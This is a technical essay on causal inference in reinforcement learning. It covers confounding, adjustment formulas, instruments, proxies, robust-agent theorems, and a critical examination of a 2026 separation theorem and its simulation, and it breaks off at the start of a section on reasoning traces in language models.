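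Their theorem generalises this. A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. If a learner's estimates become accurate and its probability of taking the action it estimates to be best approaches 1, then any policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable in the situations it keeps encountering. In this version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only strongly ratifiable policy. If an agent stops exploring, its policy only has to meet a weaker condition, which every deterministic policy satisfies, so it could keep taking one box and earn more than it would by taking both.

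The policy is a common cause because it influences both the action and the contents of the box. Suppose an agent spends half its time on a policy with p = 0.9 and half on one with p = 0.1. In the combined record, taking one box earns 8.2 on average and taking both earns 6.8, although taking both earns 5 more within each policy. The same reversal occurred in the clinic example, where the patient's age was the common cause. Drawing actions at random from a fixed policy removes the confounding and correctly shows that taking both boxes has a direct effect of +5.

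But unlike a patient's age or a lesion, the policy is something that learning changes. The effect of an action under a fixed policy is therefore the wrong quantity for choosing between policies, and the association in the combined record at least points to the better one. Policy-gradient methods can make the same mistake as value-based ones. The average reward is 5 + 5p, so its true gradient is +5, but the usual estimate holds the value of each action fixed as p changes and comes out at −5. (Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to later work.)

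*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified learners in Newcomb's problem settled on the action with the highest expected utility. This need not contradict the theorem. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one where each action has its own average reward. With the original prizes and 90% accuracy, taking one box earns $900,000 on average and taking both earns $101,000, so a learner that compares averages takes one box.

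A ratifiable policy can also be the best one, as in Death in Damascus. The agent chooses between two cities and survives only if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other one. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. But an agent that takes the action it rates highest, except for occasional random trials, never mixes equally, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy repels a common type of learner that chooses higher-rated actions with higher probability. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, their simulated learners kept switching between actions, though there is no proof that they would never settle.

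In a more realistic case, Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, and careful driving does better in this trial because it prevents accidents and makes journeys only modestly longer. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, other drivers start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The trial correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it could not measure the effect of being known to drive carefully. That would require comparing whole policies, each in place long enough for other drivers to react.

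## What further information separates the two explanations?

An agent often cannot randomise its actions, for example because it has only a fixed record or because the trial would be unethical. It then cannot distinguish models A and B, the two vitamin models that share one table of actions and outcomes, unless it adds other information to the table or makes further assumptions. Statisticians and economists have found several additions that work, but each depends on a condition that the agent cannot fully verify.

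### Recording what influenced the action

The most obvious addition is a record of the common cause. A back-door path is a route through the causal graph from X to Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, such as X ← C → Y. If a set of recorded variables Z blocks every such path, and no variable in Z is an effect of X, then

P(Y|do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y|x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values z. This is back-door adjustment, and the reweighting of the kidney-stone patients by stone size was an example of it. In reinforcement learning, da Costa Cunha and colleagues apply the same formula separately in each state of the environment.

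Under Schulte and Poupart's lemma, it is enough for Z to contain the direct causes of the action, even if the common cause is not among them. If a comfortable income leads people to take vitamins only by giving them access to a doctor who recommends vitamins, Z can include the recommendations and leave out income. Similarly, an agent that learns from a clinician's decisions needs to know only the information the clinician based them on.

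If the clinician also noticed that a patient looked pale and did not write it down, the adjusted figure may still be wrong, and the record won't show the error. Adjusting for too much can also mislead. Suppose vitamins and health are unrelated, half the population takes vitamins and half stays well. People visit a clinic if they take vitamins, to collect them, or if they are ill. Among the visitors, everyone who doesn't take vitamins is ill, while half of those who do are well. Vitamins therefore appear to work when only visitors are compared, because both taking vitamins and being ill lead people to visit.

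The formula also works only if every action occurs at every value of z, so even a record of income would not help in model B.

### Recording how the action works

The front-door formula needs no measurement of the common cause. It uses an intermediate variable M between the action and the outcome, such as the level of a vitamin in the blood. M must carry the whole effect of X on Y. The hidden cause may influence M only through X, and no other hidden cause may link M to X or to Y. Then

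P(Y|do(X = x)) = Σₘ P(m|x) Σₓ′ P(Y|m, x′) P(x′)

The inner sum computes the effect of M on Y by back-door adjustment for the recorded variable X. The outer sum combines that effect with the effect of X on M, which needs no adjustment because X and M have no common cause.

Suppose 90% of people who take vitamins have a high blood level, as do 10% of those who don't. We can extend models A and B so that they still share their table of X and Y but differ once M is in the record:

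| Chance of staying well | Extended model A | Extended model B |
|---|---|---|
| No vitamins, low level | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| No vitamins, high level | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| Vitamins, low level | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| Vitamins, high level | 0.875 | 0.8 |

In model A, health follows the blood level. The inner sum is 0.875 for a high level and 0.125 for a low one, so the formula gives 0.8 with vitamins and 0.2 without. In model B, health follows income, and vitamin-taking is the only indicator of income. The inner sum is 0.5 for either level, so the formula gives 0.5 with or without vitamins. The data that distinguish the two models come from people whose blood level differs from what their behaviour would predict. If the level always matched the action, the formula could not be used.

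In a third model, vitamins do work, but by a route that bypasses the blood level. Income has no effect, and people stay well with probability 0.8 if they take vitamins and 0.2 if they don't, whatever their blood level. This model gives exactly the probabilities in the column for model B, so the formula returns an effect of zero when the true effect is 0.6. Measuring M settles the question only if we already know that vitamins can't work except through the blood level.

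### An outside push on the action

An instrument is a variable that pushes the action one way or the other and has no other connection with the outcome. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits*, list three conditions for an instrument Z. It must change the distribution of X (relevance), it must not affect Y except through X (exclusion), and it must be independent of the hidden cause (unconfoundedness). If Y is f(X) plus an error that contains the hidden cause's contribution, the error averages zero at every value of Z, and so

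E[Y|Z] = E[f(X)|Z]

All the variables in this equation are observable. If X raises Y by the same amount β for everyone, comparing two values of the instrument gives

β = (E[Y|Z=1] − E[Y|Z=0]) / (E[X|Z=1] − E[X|Z=0])

Suppose half the population has a comfortable income, and a lottery sends vouchers for free vitamins to half the population. Without a voucher, 80% of people with a comfortable income take vitamins and 20% of the others do. With a voucher, the figures are 90% and 70%. The chance of staying well is 0.2, plus 0.2 for taking vitamins and 0.4 for having a comfortable income. The share staying well is 0.38 higher among people who take vitamins than among people who don't, which is almost twice the true effect of vitamins. The voucher raises the share taking vitamins from 0.5 to 0.8 and the share staying well from 0.50 to 0.56. Dividing the second increase by the first gives 0.06/0.3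 = 0.2, the true effect, without any data on income.

The recommendations that an agent made by coin toss can also serve as an instrument, even though half the recipients ignored them. They changed the share staying well by 0.3 and the share taking vitamins by 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives the full effect of vitamins, 0.6.

Small violations of the exclusion condition can cause large errors in the estimate. If the voucher comes with a leaflet on diet that raises the chance of staying well by 0.03, the ratio becomes 0.09/0.3 = 0.3, which is 1.5 times the true value. The division magnifies the error, especially when the instrument is weak. If only 5% of people had responded to the voucher, the same leaflet would have added 0.6 to the estimate. Gong and Zhang's example may also violate the condition. In it, a conference that the analyst doesn't know about raises both the price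 of air tickets and their sales. The cost of fuel serves as the instrument because it is supposed to affect sales only through the ticket price, but expensive fuel also makes driving more expensive, which could lead more people to fly.

If vitamins help some people more than others, the ratio gives the average effect on people who took vitamins because of the voucher, provided the voucher discouraged nobody from taking them. These people may differ from those an agent has to advise.

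In a sequence of decisions, an earlier state can serve as the instrument. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, describes a program that learns to fly a quadcopter from a human pilot. A gust of wind disturbs two of the pilot's actions in a row. The first disturbance changes the quadcopter's position, so it tends to be slightly too far left before it moves further left, and a program that copies this relation will swerve. The position before the gust can't depend on the gust, but it influences the next position, so Swamy uses it as the instrument. In simulated control tasks, this method matched the expert, while direct imitation performed poorly. The method depends on the wind being brief, because a gust that had already begun when the earlier position was recorded would have influenced that position too.

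### Two imperfect readings of the hidden cause

Swamy's other example is a stop sign that a human driver sees but the learner's sensors miss. The learner might still infer the sign because all the other cars slow down. Their speed is a proxy for the hidden cause, meaning an observable variable that depends on it.

Back-door adjustment with an imperfect proxy for the common cause removes only part of the error. Suppose vitamins do nothing and half the population has a comfortable income. Among people with a comfortable income, 80% take vitamins and 80% stay well. Among everyone else, both figures are 20%. Within each income group, taking vitamins and staying well are independent. Then 68% of people who take vitamins stay well, compared with 32% of those who don't, and the difference is a false effect of 0.36. If car ownership matches having a comfortable income nine times out of ten, adjusting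 for it reduces the false effect to 0.17, nearly half its original size.

A second proxy can remove the rest. Suppose home ownership also matches income nine times out of ten. Among people who take vitamins, 88% of home owners have a car and 78% stay well, compared with 35% and 38% of renters. The share who stay well therefore rises by 0.75 points for each point rise in car ownership. Among all vitamin takers, 74% have a car, compared with 50% of the population. If their incomes were typical of the population, car ownership would be 24 points lower and the share who stay well would be 18 points lower, falling from 68% to 50%. The same calculation for people who don't take vitamins raises their share from 32% to 50%, so the estimated effect of vitamins is zero, which is correct.

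This worked because income was the only link between the two proxies, home ownership had no effect on health, and vitamins had no effect on car ownership. If age influenced home ownership and health as well, the slope of 0.75 would be wrong. The proxies must also vary with the hidden cause among people who take the same action. In model B, everyone who takes vitamins has a comfortable income, so the slope would be zero divided by zero. When the hidden cause has more than two values, the division becomes a matrix inversion, and the proxies need at least as many values as the hidden cause.

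Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply this method to a decision process with many steps. An expert who knows the state and a hidden context chooses the actions, but the record contains only states, actions and rewards. The expected reward of a policy that sees only the state depends on the hidden context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos rewrite this expected reward as a product of matrices estimated from the record, using past and present observations as the two proxies. This requires certain matrices to be invertible. They point out that this condition fails if the context is drawn afresh at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about the present context.

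They tested the method on a simulated patient with four observable states of health, from stable to critical, and a hidden risk that is either low or high. The corrected model predicted the patient's course better than an uncorrected one from the second step on, but the policy learned from it earned only about 1.4% more. The test also doesn't meet a condition of the theorem. One of the matrices that must have an inverse has eight rows, one for each combination of state and context, and four columns, one for each observable state, so it isn't square and can't have an inverse. The method corrects only the rewards and takes the probabilities of moving between states directly from the expert's record, where the hidden risk still affects them.

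Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report a much larger gain, 65% more reward, for a proxy method in confounded environments that they built themselves.

### Restrictions on the mechanisms

Every method so far needs a variable besides X and Y. With only those two, an agent has to assume that the mechanisms have a restricted form. Each graph can then produce only some distributions, so an observed distribution may fit only one graph.

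**Linear effects without normal noise.** The linear model is again X = αC + U_X and Y = βX + γC + U_Y. If each of C, U_X and U_Y is nearly always zero and occasionally large, and two of them are rarely large at once, we can read the causes off a plot of Y against X. With a direct effect and no common cause, a large change in X also changes Y, which gives points on a line with slope β, and a large U_Y gives points on a vertical line. With a common cause and no direct effect, the points lie on three lines. A large C gives a sloping line, a large U_Y gives a vertical line, and a large U_X gives a horizontal line, which rules out a direct effect because X changes and Y doesn't.

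Less extreme non-normal noise also leaves traces of the slopes, which statistical methods can recover from enough data. When the noise is normal, the plot is an elliptical cloud without these traces, because independent normal variables add up to another normal variable. The data therefore can't separate the two explanations in a linear model with normal noise.

Even when the noise is not normal, the answer may be incomplete. If there is both a direct effect and a common cause, jolts to U_X give a line with slope β and jolts to C give a line with slope β + γ/α. If the slopes are 0.2 and 1, the direct effect is one of them, but we can't tell which. If one slope is zero, either X has no effect on Y or C's direct influence on Y exactly cancels its influence through X. Faithfulness did not help with an arbitrary table, but here it rules out the cancellation. However, if X has no noise of its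 own, as in model B, the line with slope zero never appears, and a common cause looks just like a direct effect.

**Additive noise.** Here a direct effect has the form Y = f(X) + U_Y, where f may be a curve but the noise U_Y must be independent of X. We can test this by fitting the curve and checking whether the scatter around it is the same for every X. For example, suppose X and Y have only a common cause C, which is 0 or 1. X is C plus a fair coin toss (also 0 or 1), and Y is C plus a little noise. C must be 0 when X is 0 and 1 when X is 2, but it could be either when X is 1, so Y varies far more when X is 1 than when X is 0 or 2. A direct effect with additive noise can't produce that pattern. But a direct effect whose noise is larger at moderate values of X can, and the data do not show whether we have that or a common cause. For linear effects with normal noise, the scatter is the same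 for every X under either explanation, so the test can't distinguish them.

In *Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2020), Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues limit how complex the hidden cause may be. Without this limit, a copy of X or Y could always serve as the common cause. They therefore look for the simplest variable that makes X and Y independent once its value is known. If that variable is simple enough, they conclude that a common cause explains the whole association.

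A cause with only two values shows why this can work. Suppose people take a low, medium or high dose of vitamins, and their health is poor, fair or good. If a two-valued income accounts for everything, each dose group is a mixture of the same two kinds of people, and its health record must be a mixture of the same two records:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 53% | 30% | 17% |
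| Medium dose | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| High dose | 17% | 30% | 53% |

The medium group here is exactly halfway between the other two. A direct effect need not follow this rule. No two-valued common cause could produce figures of 20%, 60% and 20% for the medium dose. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that if a direct effect is present and its probabilities are drawn at random, there is zero probability that a common cause with fewer values than both X and Y can account for the table.

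They also measure complexity by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and less for a variable that nearly always has the same value. For two-valued X and Y, they prove only that the share of models in which the test works approaches 1 as the entropy of the hidden cause approaches zero. For variables with more values, the claim is a conjecture supported by simulations. *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* (2018), from the same group, had already proposed a similar conjecture.

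We can apply the test to the table that models A and B share. The simplest common cause that produces this table is a trait that 37.5% of people carry. All carriers take vitamins and stay well, while everyone else takes vitamins with probability 0.2 and, independently, stays well with probability 0.2. This trait has an entropy of 0.95 bits. Kocaoglu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 times the smaller of the entropies of X and Y, which is 0.8 bits here. The trait's entropy is above the threshold, so the test indicates a direct effect. This is correct for model A but wrong for model B, whose hidden cause is a fair coin with an entropy of 1 bit.

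The method assumes that all the hidden causes together are simple, which is hard to believe when they include income, diet, education and everything else that affects health. It also assumes that the action does not work solely through a simple intermediate variable, because it would then mistake X → M → Y for a common cause. Most pairs in a standard collection of real causes and effects exceeded the threshold, which supports the assumption about intermediate variables but doesn't show how complex hidden causes usually are. When the test finds an effect, it doesn't show whether a common cause is also present.

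### Many changed environments

An agent may also face many versions of its problem, each changed in a different way. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well in enough of these versions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. A shift is an intervention on the environment that sets a variable to a constant or to a function of its original value. A shift can also be a random choice among several such changes, with known probabilities. The agent knows which shift has occurred but can't retrain after it. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy under that shift.

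For almost all such problems, the best policies under all these shifts together determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward, including variables the agent never sees. Policies with regret of at most a small δ determine the probabilities with an error roughly proportional to δ, and the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for every shift. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains that to keep the reward high when things change, the agent must know how the reward depends on its immediate causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

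The proof finds the point at which the best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a person will stay well, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. X, taking vitamins, is now part of the environment, not the agent's action. In each shifted version of the environment, someone gives the person vitamins with probability p, and otherwise makes him ill. His chance of staying well is then p × P(Y=1|do(X=1)). In model A this is 0.8p, so the agent should bet on health once p exceeds 0.625. In model B it is 0.5p, so the agent should bet on illness for every p below 1. An observer who sees only the bets can find the value p* at which they change and calculate P(Y=1|do(X=1)) = 1/(2p*).

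If the agent may lose up to 0.05 in each version, its bets in model A could change at any p between 0.59 and 0.66, so the observer's estimate would lie between 0.76 and 0.84. In simulations with 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables, Richens and Everitt likewise found that the recovered graph and probabilities became less accurate as the permitted regret grew.

This is consistent with the claim that rewards can't separate the two graphs, because models A and B agree only on the rewards of one environment with one way of choosing X. Under the shift with p = 0.8, a bet on health wins 64% of the time in model A and 40% in model B. Rewards depend on interventional probabilities only when they are gathered under interventions.

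In the same example, an agent with only the original table has identical training data in models A and B, so it must bet on health with the same probability in both. Whatever that probability is, the agent will lose at least 0.12 per bet in one model or the other when p = 0.8. Richens and Everitt point out that a reward for adapting gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its training data do not identify. Their theorem establishes what a robust agent must know, but not that reward will produce such an agent.

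The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and the best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. Richens and Everitt expect that success over a smaller set of shifts would reveal only part of the graph. Assuming that the agent knows the shift is less restrictive than it seems, because an agent that does well without this information could ignore it. The proof shows only that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's policy, not that the agent stores one in any recognisable form.

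The original theorem also excludes decisions that influence the reward by changing the environment, as most actions in reinforcement learning do. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) calls this a strong assumption and notes that the result covers only single agents making single decisions. Richens and Everitt expected that the restriction could be removed, because it mainly simplified their proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

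Varying the agent's goals does not replace varying the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover an environment's dynamics from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals in it. But such an agent can predict the results of its own actions without knowing whether either of two simultaneous variables, Xₜ and Yₜ, causes the other.

### What each method asks of the agent

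| Method | What the agent must obtain | What it must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | A record of what influenced the action | No other common cause remains |
| Front-door formula | A record of an intermediate step | The action has no other route to the outcome, and no hidden cause acts on the step directly |
| Instrument | A push on the action from outside | The push affects the outcome only through the action |
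| Proxies | At least two readings of the hidden cause | The hidden cause is the only link between them |
| Restricted mechanisms | Nothing beyond X and Y | Causes act in the assumed way |
| Changed environments | Experience or knowledge of many interventions | Each intervention changes only what it is supposed to change |

Back-door adjustment, the front-door formula and proxies require more measurement, which an agent's designer can often arrange. An instrument or a changed environment usually requires the cooperation of someone else, such as a lottery organiser or a developer who alters the training tasks. It gives the agent something close to an experiment, and the person who arranged it may know how it was done. That knowledge would support the method's assumptions better than anything in the agent's own record.

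An agent can assume restrictions on mechanisms without collecting new data, but these assumptions have the least support when it knows nothing about the field. They also don't help with the vitamin table, because the linear and additive-noise models are meant for quantities, not yes-or-no variables, and the entropy test gives the same result for models A and B. An agent that has only that table needs evidence from another source.

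## What does the 2026 separation theorem prove?

An agent that has only a table of actions and outcomes can't distinguish model A from model B. Chang and Geng present this as showing that an agent rewarded only for outcomes cannot rule out a false effect, while an agent that also checks its causal predictions can. Their proof supports a narrower claim, because only the agent that checks its predictions gets experimental data.

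The separation theorem is Theorem 3 in the fourth version of the paper. Chang published the first version, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, alone on 12 February 2026. Theorem 3 in that version, which is now Theorem 2, showed that an agent that intervenes on X often enough will learn P(Y|do(X)).

### The two parts of the theorem

The environment has the same graph as model B, X ← C → Y. According to part (i), no reinforcement learning algorithm whose reward depends only on X and Y can rule out an arrow X → Y. According to part (ii), a learner that also records what happens when it sets the value of X can rule out the arrow.

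Chang and Geng call this second learner RLER. It keeps a causal graph, with a confidence for each arrow, and a log of its episodes. Each log entry contains the situation, the learner's causal hypothesis, its action, the predicted outcome, the actual outcome and the difference between the two. A language model proposes the hypotheses, but its weights never change, so all the learning takes place outside it.

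RLER tries to reduce its epistemic regret, which measures how far the graph's prediction for an intervention is from the truth:

R = Σ P̂(y|do(x)) ln [P̂(y|do(x)) / P(y|do(x))]

Here P̂ is the predicted probability, P is the true one, and the sum is over the possible outcomes y. R is zero if P̂ equals P for every outcome and positive otherwise. Suppose a learner in model B believes model A, so it expects 80% of people to stay well if it gives them vitamins. In fact 50% do, so its epistemic regret is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The learner has an error to correct even if no other action would have brought more reward.

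### The proof

The proof of part (i) begins with the association that C creates between X and Y. The algorithm observes only pairs (X, Y), and an arrow X → Y would explain the association equally well. Chang and Geng argue that, by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, the algorithm cannot use observational data to rule out that arrow. They add that any model that predicts P(Y|X) correctly receives the maximum reward, so the reward does not favour the true graph.

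The first step of the argument requires the faithfulness assumption. If C consisted of two separate coin tosses, with X copying one and Y copying the other, X and Y would have a common cause but no association. The argument is otherwise sound for observational data, and the pair construction is enough to prove its conclusion without the hierarchy theorem.

Chang and Geng assume without argument that an algorithm that observes only pairs (X, Y) has observational data. The algorithm could have chosen every X by tossing a coin, which would make the pairs experimental data. Chang and Geng's remark about maximum reward has a similar problem. It describes a learner that earns reward by predicting Y from a given X, but a learner that earns reward by choosing X needs to know P(Y|do(X)).

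In part (ii), the log contains outcomes from episodes in which RLER set X itself, and these show that P(Y|do(X)) = P(Y). Hypotheses that include X → Y predict that setting X changes the distribution of Y, so prediction errors accumulate around that arrow. After enough errors, the language model suggests a hidden variable C. RLER adds C to its graph if C explains the association between X and Y, fits the logged interventions and does not already follow from the graph.

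### Rewards or data?

Chang and Geng's own Theorem 1 explains where RLER's experimental data come from. It assumes that the agent's control signal alone determines X, independently of X's usual causes and noise, and that setting X leaves every other equation in the model unchanged. The physical act of setting X to x then has the same result as the do-operator:

P(Y|A(X ← x)) = P(Y|do(X = x))

where A is the act. The proof is short, because an act that meets these conditions replaces the equation for X with a constant, as the do-operator does by definition.

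Theorem 1 does not involve reward, so it applies equally to an agent that earns a point for each person who stays well and stores only its average rewards. If that agent hands out vitamins by coin toss in model B, its average rewards with and without vitamins both approach 0.5. Its data then contain no association for an arrow X → Y to explain, so the argument of part (i) cannot be made.

Chang and Geng also calculate how many interventions are enough. To estimate the probabilities of k possible outcomes to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, the agent needs

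N ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

interventions for each action. To tell a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.5, we can set ε to 0.15. With two outcomes and δ = 0.05, N is 98. This bound applies to anyone who counts outcomes, whether or not they wrote down a prediction first.

The theorem thus changes two things at once, the data and what the learner does with them. Varying them separately gives four cases:

| | Average rewards only | Predictions logged and checked |
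|---|---|---|
| X depends on C | Cannot exclude X → Y (part i) | Cannot exclude X → Y |
| The agent sets X independently of C | Can exclude X → Y | Can exclude X → Y (part ii) |

RLER's rule for revising its graph shows why checking predictions does not help when X depends on C. The confidence in an arrow is roughly s/(s + r), where s log entries support the arrow and r count against it. RLER removes the arrow if its confidence is below a lower threshold and strengthens it if its confidence is above an upper one. Suppose a correct prediction counts as support, the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.7, and the learner predicts that people will stay well if and only if they take vitamins.

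When people choose for themselves, this prediction is right 80% of the time in both models, so the learner strengthens the arrow even in model B, where it is false. When the learner assigns vitamins by coin toss, the prediction is still right 80% of the time in model A but only 50% in model B, so the learner removes the false arrow. The separation is therefore between observational and interventional data, which correspond to the first two levels of Pearl's hierarchy. Changing the reward does not remove it.

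### When setting X is not enough

Chang's first version lists direct physical manipulation, database writes, code execution and API calls (requests from one program to another) as actions that satisfy the independence condition. This list is too broad, because an agent can write a value into a database itself and still have chosen that value for a reason connected with C. For example, the agent that gave vitamins to people who had stayed well the month before handed out every pill itself, and vitamins still appeared to work. Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that such an agent must also take account of whatever it based its choice on.

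The first version also includes a corollary called "confounder immunity", according to which P(Y|A(X ← x), Z) = P(Y|A(X ← x)) for a common cause Z. Knowing Z would then give no further information about Y once the agent has set X. But in model B, people given vitamins stay well 80% of the time if they have a comfortable income and 20% of the time if they don't.

### What a log of predictions adds

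Chang and Geng's best reply is that an agent with access to experimental data may not use them. As long as taking vitamins carries no penalty, a false belief that they work does not lower the reward of an agent in model B, so training on reward does not correct the belief. A simple policy-gradient learner adjusts its policy after each episode and then discards the episode. It may never compare the two actions' success rates, although its experience would have allowed it to. If the agent's predictions are logged, the false belief can be measured as prediction error.

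This is true of some learners, but part (i) covers all algorithms, and many of them do compare predicted and actual outcomes. A bandit algorithm corrects each running average Q in proportion to r − Q. If the reward r is Y, this is the difference between the predicted and the actual outcome, which RLER also records (with the opposite sign). The algorithm's two averages contain the evidence against X → Y, even though it doesn't draw a causal graph.

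A log is more useful when an agent has data from several sources. Suppose the agent has 500 passive records of each action from model B and 500 coin-toss trials of each. If it pools them, people who take vitamins stay well 65% of the time and the others 35%, a false effect of 0.3. If each entry is labeled with who chose the action, the agent can separate the two sources and find a difference of 0.6 in the passive records and none in the trials. It could then infer the hidden common cause without any change to its reward.

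Chang and Geng also try to prove that penalising epistemic regret stops a learner from settling on a wrong graph. They argue that a wrong graph makes the total loss positive, so the gradient is not zero and the learner keeps revising. But a positive loss has a zero gradient at any smooth local minimum, so a learner could get stuck there.

The learner must also try the right actions. Suppose it always gives people vitamins, and half of them stay well. Model B predicts this, but so does the altered version of model B, in which only 10% would stay well without vitamins. Both models are correct about what happens when people get vitamins, so the learner's epistemic regret for that action is zero even if it has the wrong model. Chang and Geng's convergence proof assumes that the learner tries every value of X infinitely often. They attribute this to exploration driven by epistemic regret, but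 in this example the regret is zero, so it gives the learner no reason to try withholding vitamins.

### The appeal to FCI

Chang and Geng's claim that RLER's graph converges relies on FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an algorithm that infers causal graphs when there may be hidden common causes. FCI tests which observed variables are independent, with and without holding others fixed, and eliminates the graphs that conflict with the results. Where the remaining graphs differ at one end of an arrow, FCI leaves that end undetermined. Jiji Zhang proved in 2008 that FCI is complete, meaning it determines everything the independence tests can determine.

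For two associated variables X and Y, FCI reports a link with both ends undetermined, which allows X → Y, Y → X or a hidden common cause. FCI's completeness guarantees only that no other method could get more from the same independence tests. RLER can reject X → Y because X and Y become unrelated when it sets X, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theorem about FCI.

FCI can help if the log contains a third variable. For example, the agent recorded its vitamin recommendations, which it made by coin toss and which half the people ignored. In model B, the recommendation is related to taking vitamins, and taking vitamins is related to health, but the recommendation is unrelated to health. If vitamins affected health, the recommendation would normally be related to health too. FCI therefore rules out an arrow from vitamins to health, without any data on income. This is possible only because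 the agent randomised and recorded its recommendations.

Chang and Geng concede that the hidden variable RLER adds is not unique. They write that the data identify the class of graphs that make the same predictions about interventions, which is enough to reject the false arrow.

Even that conclusion depends on faithfulness. In the greedy casino, random assignment gave the same win rate on both machines because the effects of the choice cancelled out on average. A learner that compared only these two win rates would wrongly remove the causal arrow from machine choice to winning.

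### The simulation

Chang and Geng test the theorem in a simulation called CausalBench-Seq. They regard it as the only one of their experiments that meets the theorem's assumptions, because their tests of language models use written questions and involve no interventions. The environment has the theorem's graph, with linear effects and normally distributed noise. They ran 500 episodes with each of 20 random seeds and compared RLER with an outcome-only learner, which they call RLVR:

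| | Outcome-only learner | RLER | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief in X → Y | 0.989 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Final belief in C → X | 0.300 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Final belief in C → Y | 0.300 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the causal model | 0.204 | 0.988 | 1 |
| Cumulative regret | 349.22 | 8.82 | 0 |

The ratio of the two regrets is 39.6, although Chang and Geng report 38. RLER almost completely rejected the false arrow within about 50 episodes. A version of RLER with its epistemic memory reset had a regret of 66.99.

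Chang and Geng do not say what data the outcome-only learner received or how it updated its beliefs. They refer readers to the supplementary code for the simulation. Their description of the environment includes the independence condition of Theorem 1. If the outcome-only learner also set X independently of C, then X and Y were unrelated in its data, and its belief in X → Y should have fallen. If it received passive data in which X depended on C, the two learners differed in their data as well as their reward.

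Passive data would not explain a belief of 0.989 either. Part (i) shows that such data cannot rule out X → Y, but it does not show that they support it. Suppose a learner starts with an independent probability of 0.3 for each of the three arrows, then finds that X and Y are associated. Either X → Y or both arrows from C must be present. If the strength of the association favours neither explanation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of X → Y to 0.83 and that of each arrow from C to 0.42. In the simulation, the beliefs about C finished at exactly 0.300 with every seed, which suggests that the outcome-only learner could not change them. Its near-certainty about X → Y must come partly from its updating rule or its starting beliefs, not from the reward alone.

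The regret figures most likely measure error in the learner's beliefs. They can't measure lost reward on Y, because X has no effect on Y and so no choice of X can improve the outcome. *Trivium* (Chang, 2026), a follow-up paper from June, reports the same figure of 8.82 for the same simulation but calls it "temporal regret", a measure of how long an agent tolerates a wrong causal model.

The accuracy figures match one minus the average error of the three beliefs. For the outcome-only learner, the errors are 0.989, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.796 and give an accuracy of 0.204. More than half of the total error comes from the two beliefs about C, which never changed. The learner's regret averages 0.698 per episode, very close to the 0.7 error in each of those beliefs, and is the same across seeds to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence, but the forty-fold difference could largely be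 due to only RLER being able to revise its beliefs about C.

The version with the reset memory shows that RLER benefits from keeping evidence between episodes. But that version's regret is still only a fifth of the outcome-only learner's, and the data, the scoring of predictions or the updating rule could each explain the gap. Separating these explanations would require giving the outcome-only learner the same interventions and a memory for its average rewards, and also running RLER on passive data alone.

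### The restatement in *Trivium*

In the follow-up, Chang adds the missing condition, stating that outcome-only learning cannot distinguish causal from spurious structure "without an intervention channel" when the two produce the same observations. An agent may then keep a wrong causal model indefinitely without losing reward, so its temporal regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Chang proves that, under further assumptions, the temporal regret of an agent with a lasting log and a limited budget of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. If the environment changes K times and the agent can detect each change, the bound is multiplied by K.

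*Trivium* also contains an estimate of how many experiments an agent needs within an episode to decide which of m candidate effects are real. The number is of the order of

m (σ²/κ²) log T

where σ² is the variance of the noise, κ is the smallest effect the agent has to detect and T is the length of the episode. Halving κ quadruples the number of experiments, just as it would for someone comparing two average rewards.

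## Does rewarding final answers keep language models from learning causal reasoning?

Chang and Geng apply their argument to language models as well as to agents that act in an environment. Their first claim is that a record of actions and outcomes does not determine the causal graph. Extending the argument to language models adds a second claim, that a reward based only on the final answer is the same for two reasoning traces that end in the same answer, even if only one is sound. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a model could have read the results of every relevant experiment and still earn full reward for careless reasoning.

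### Two traces with the same answer

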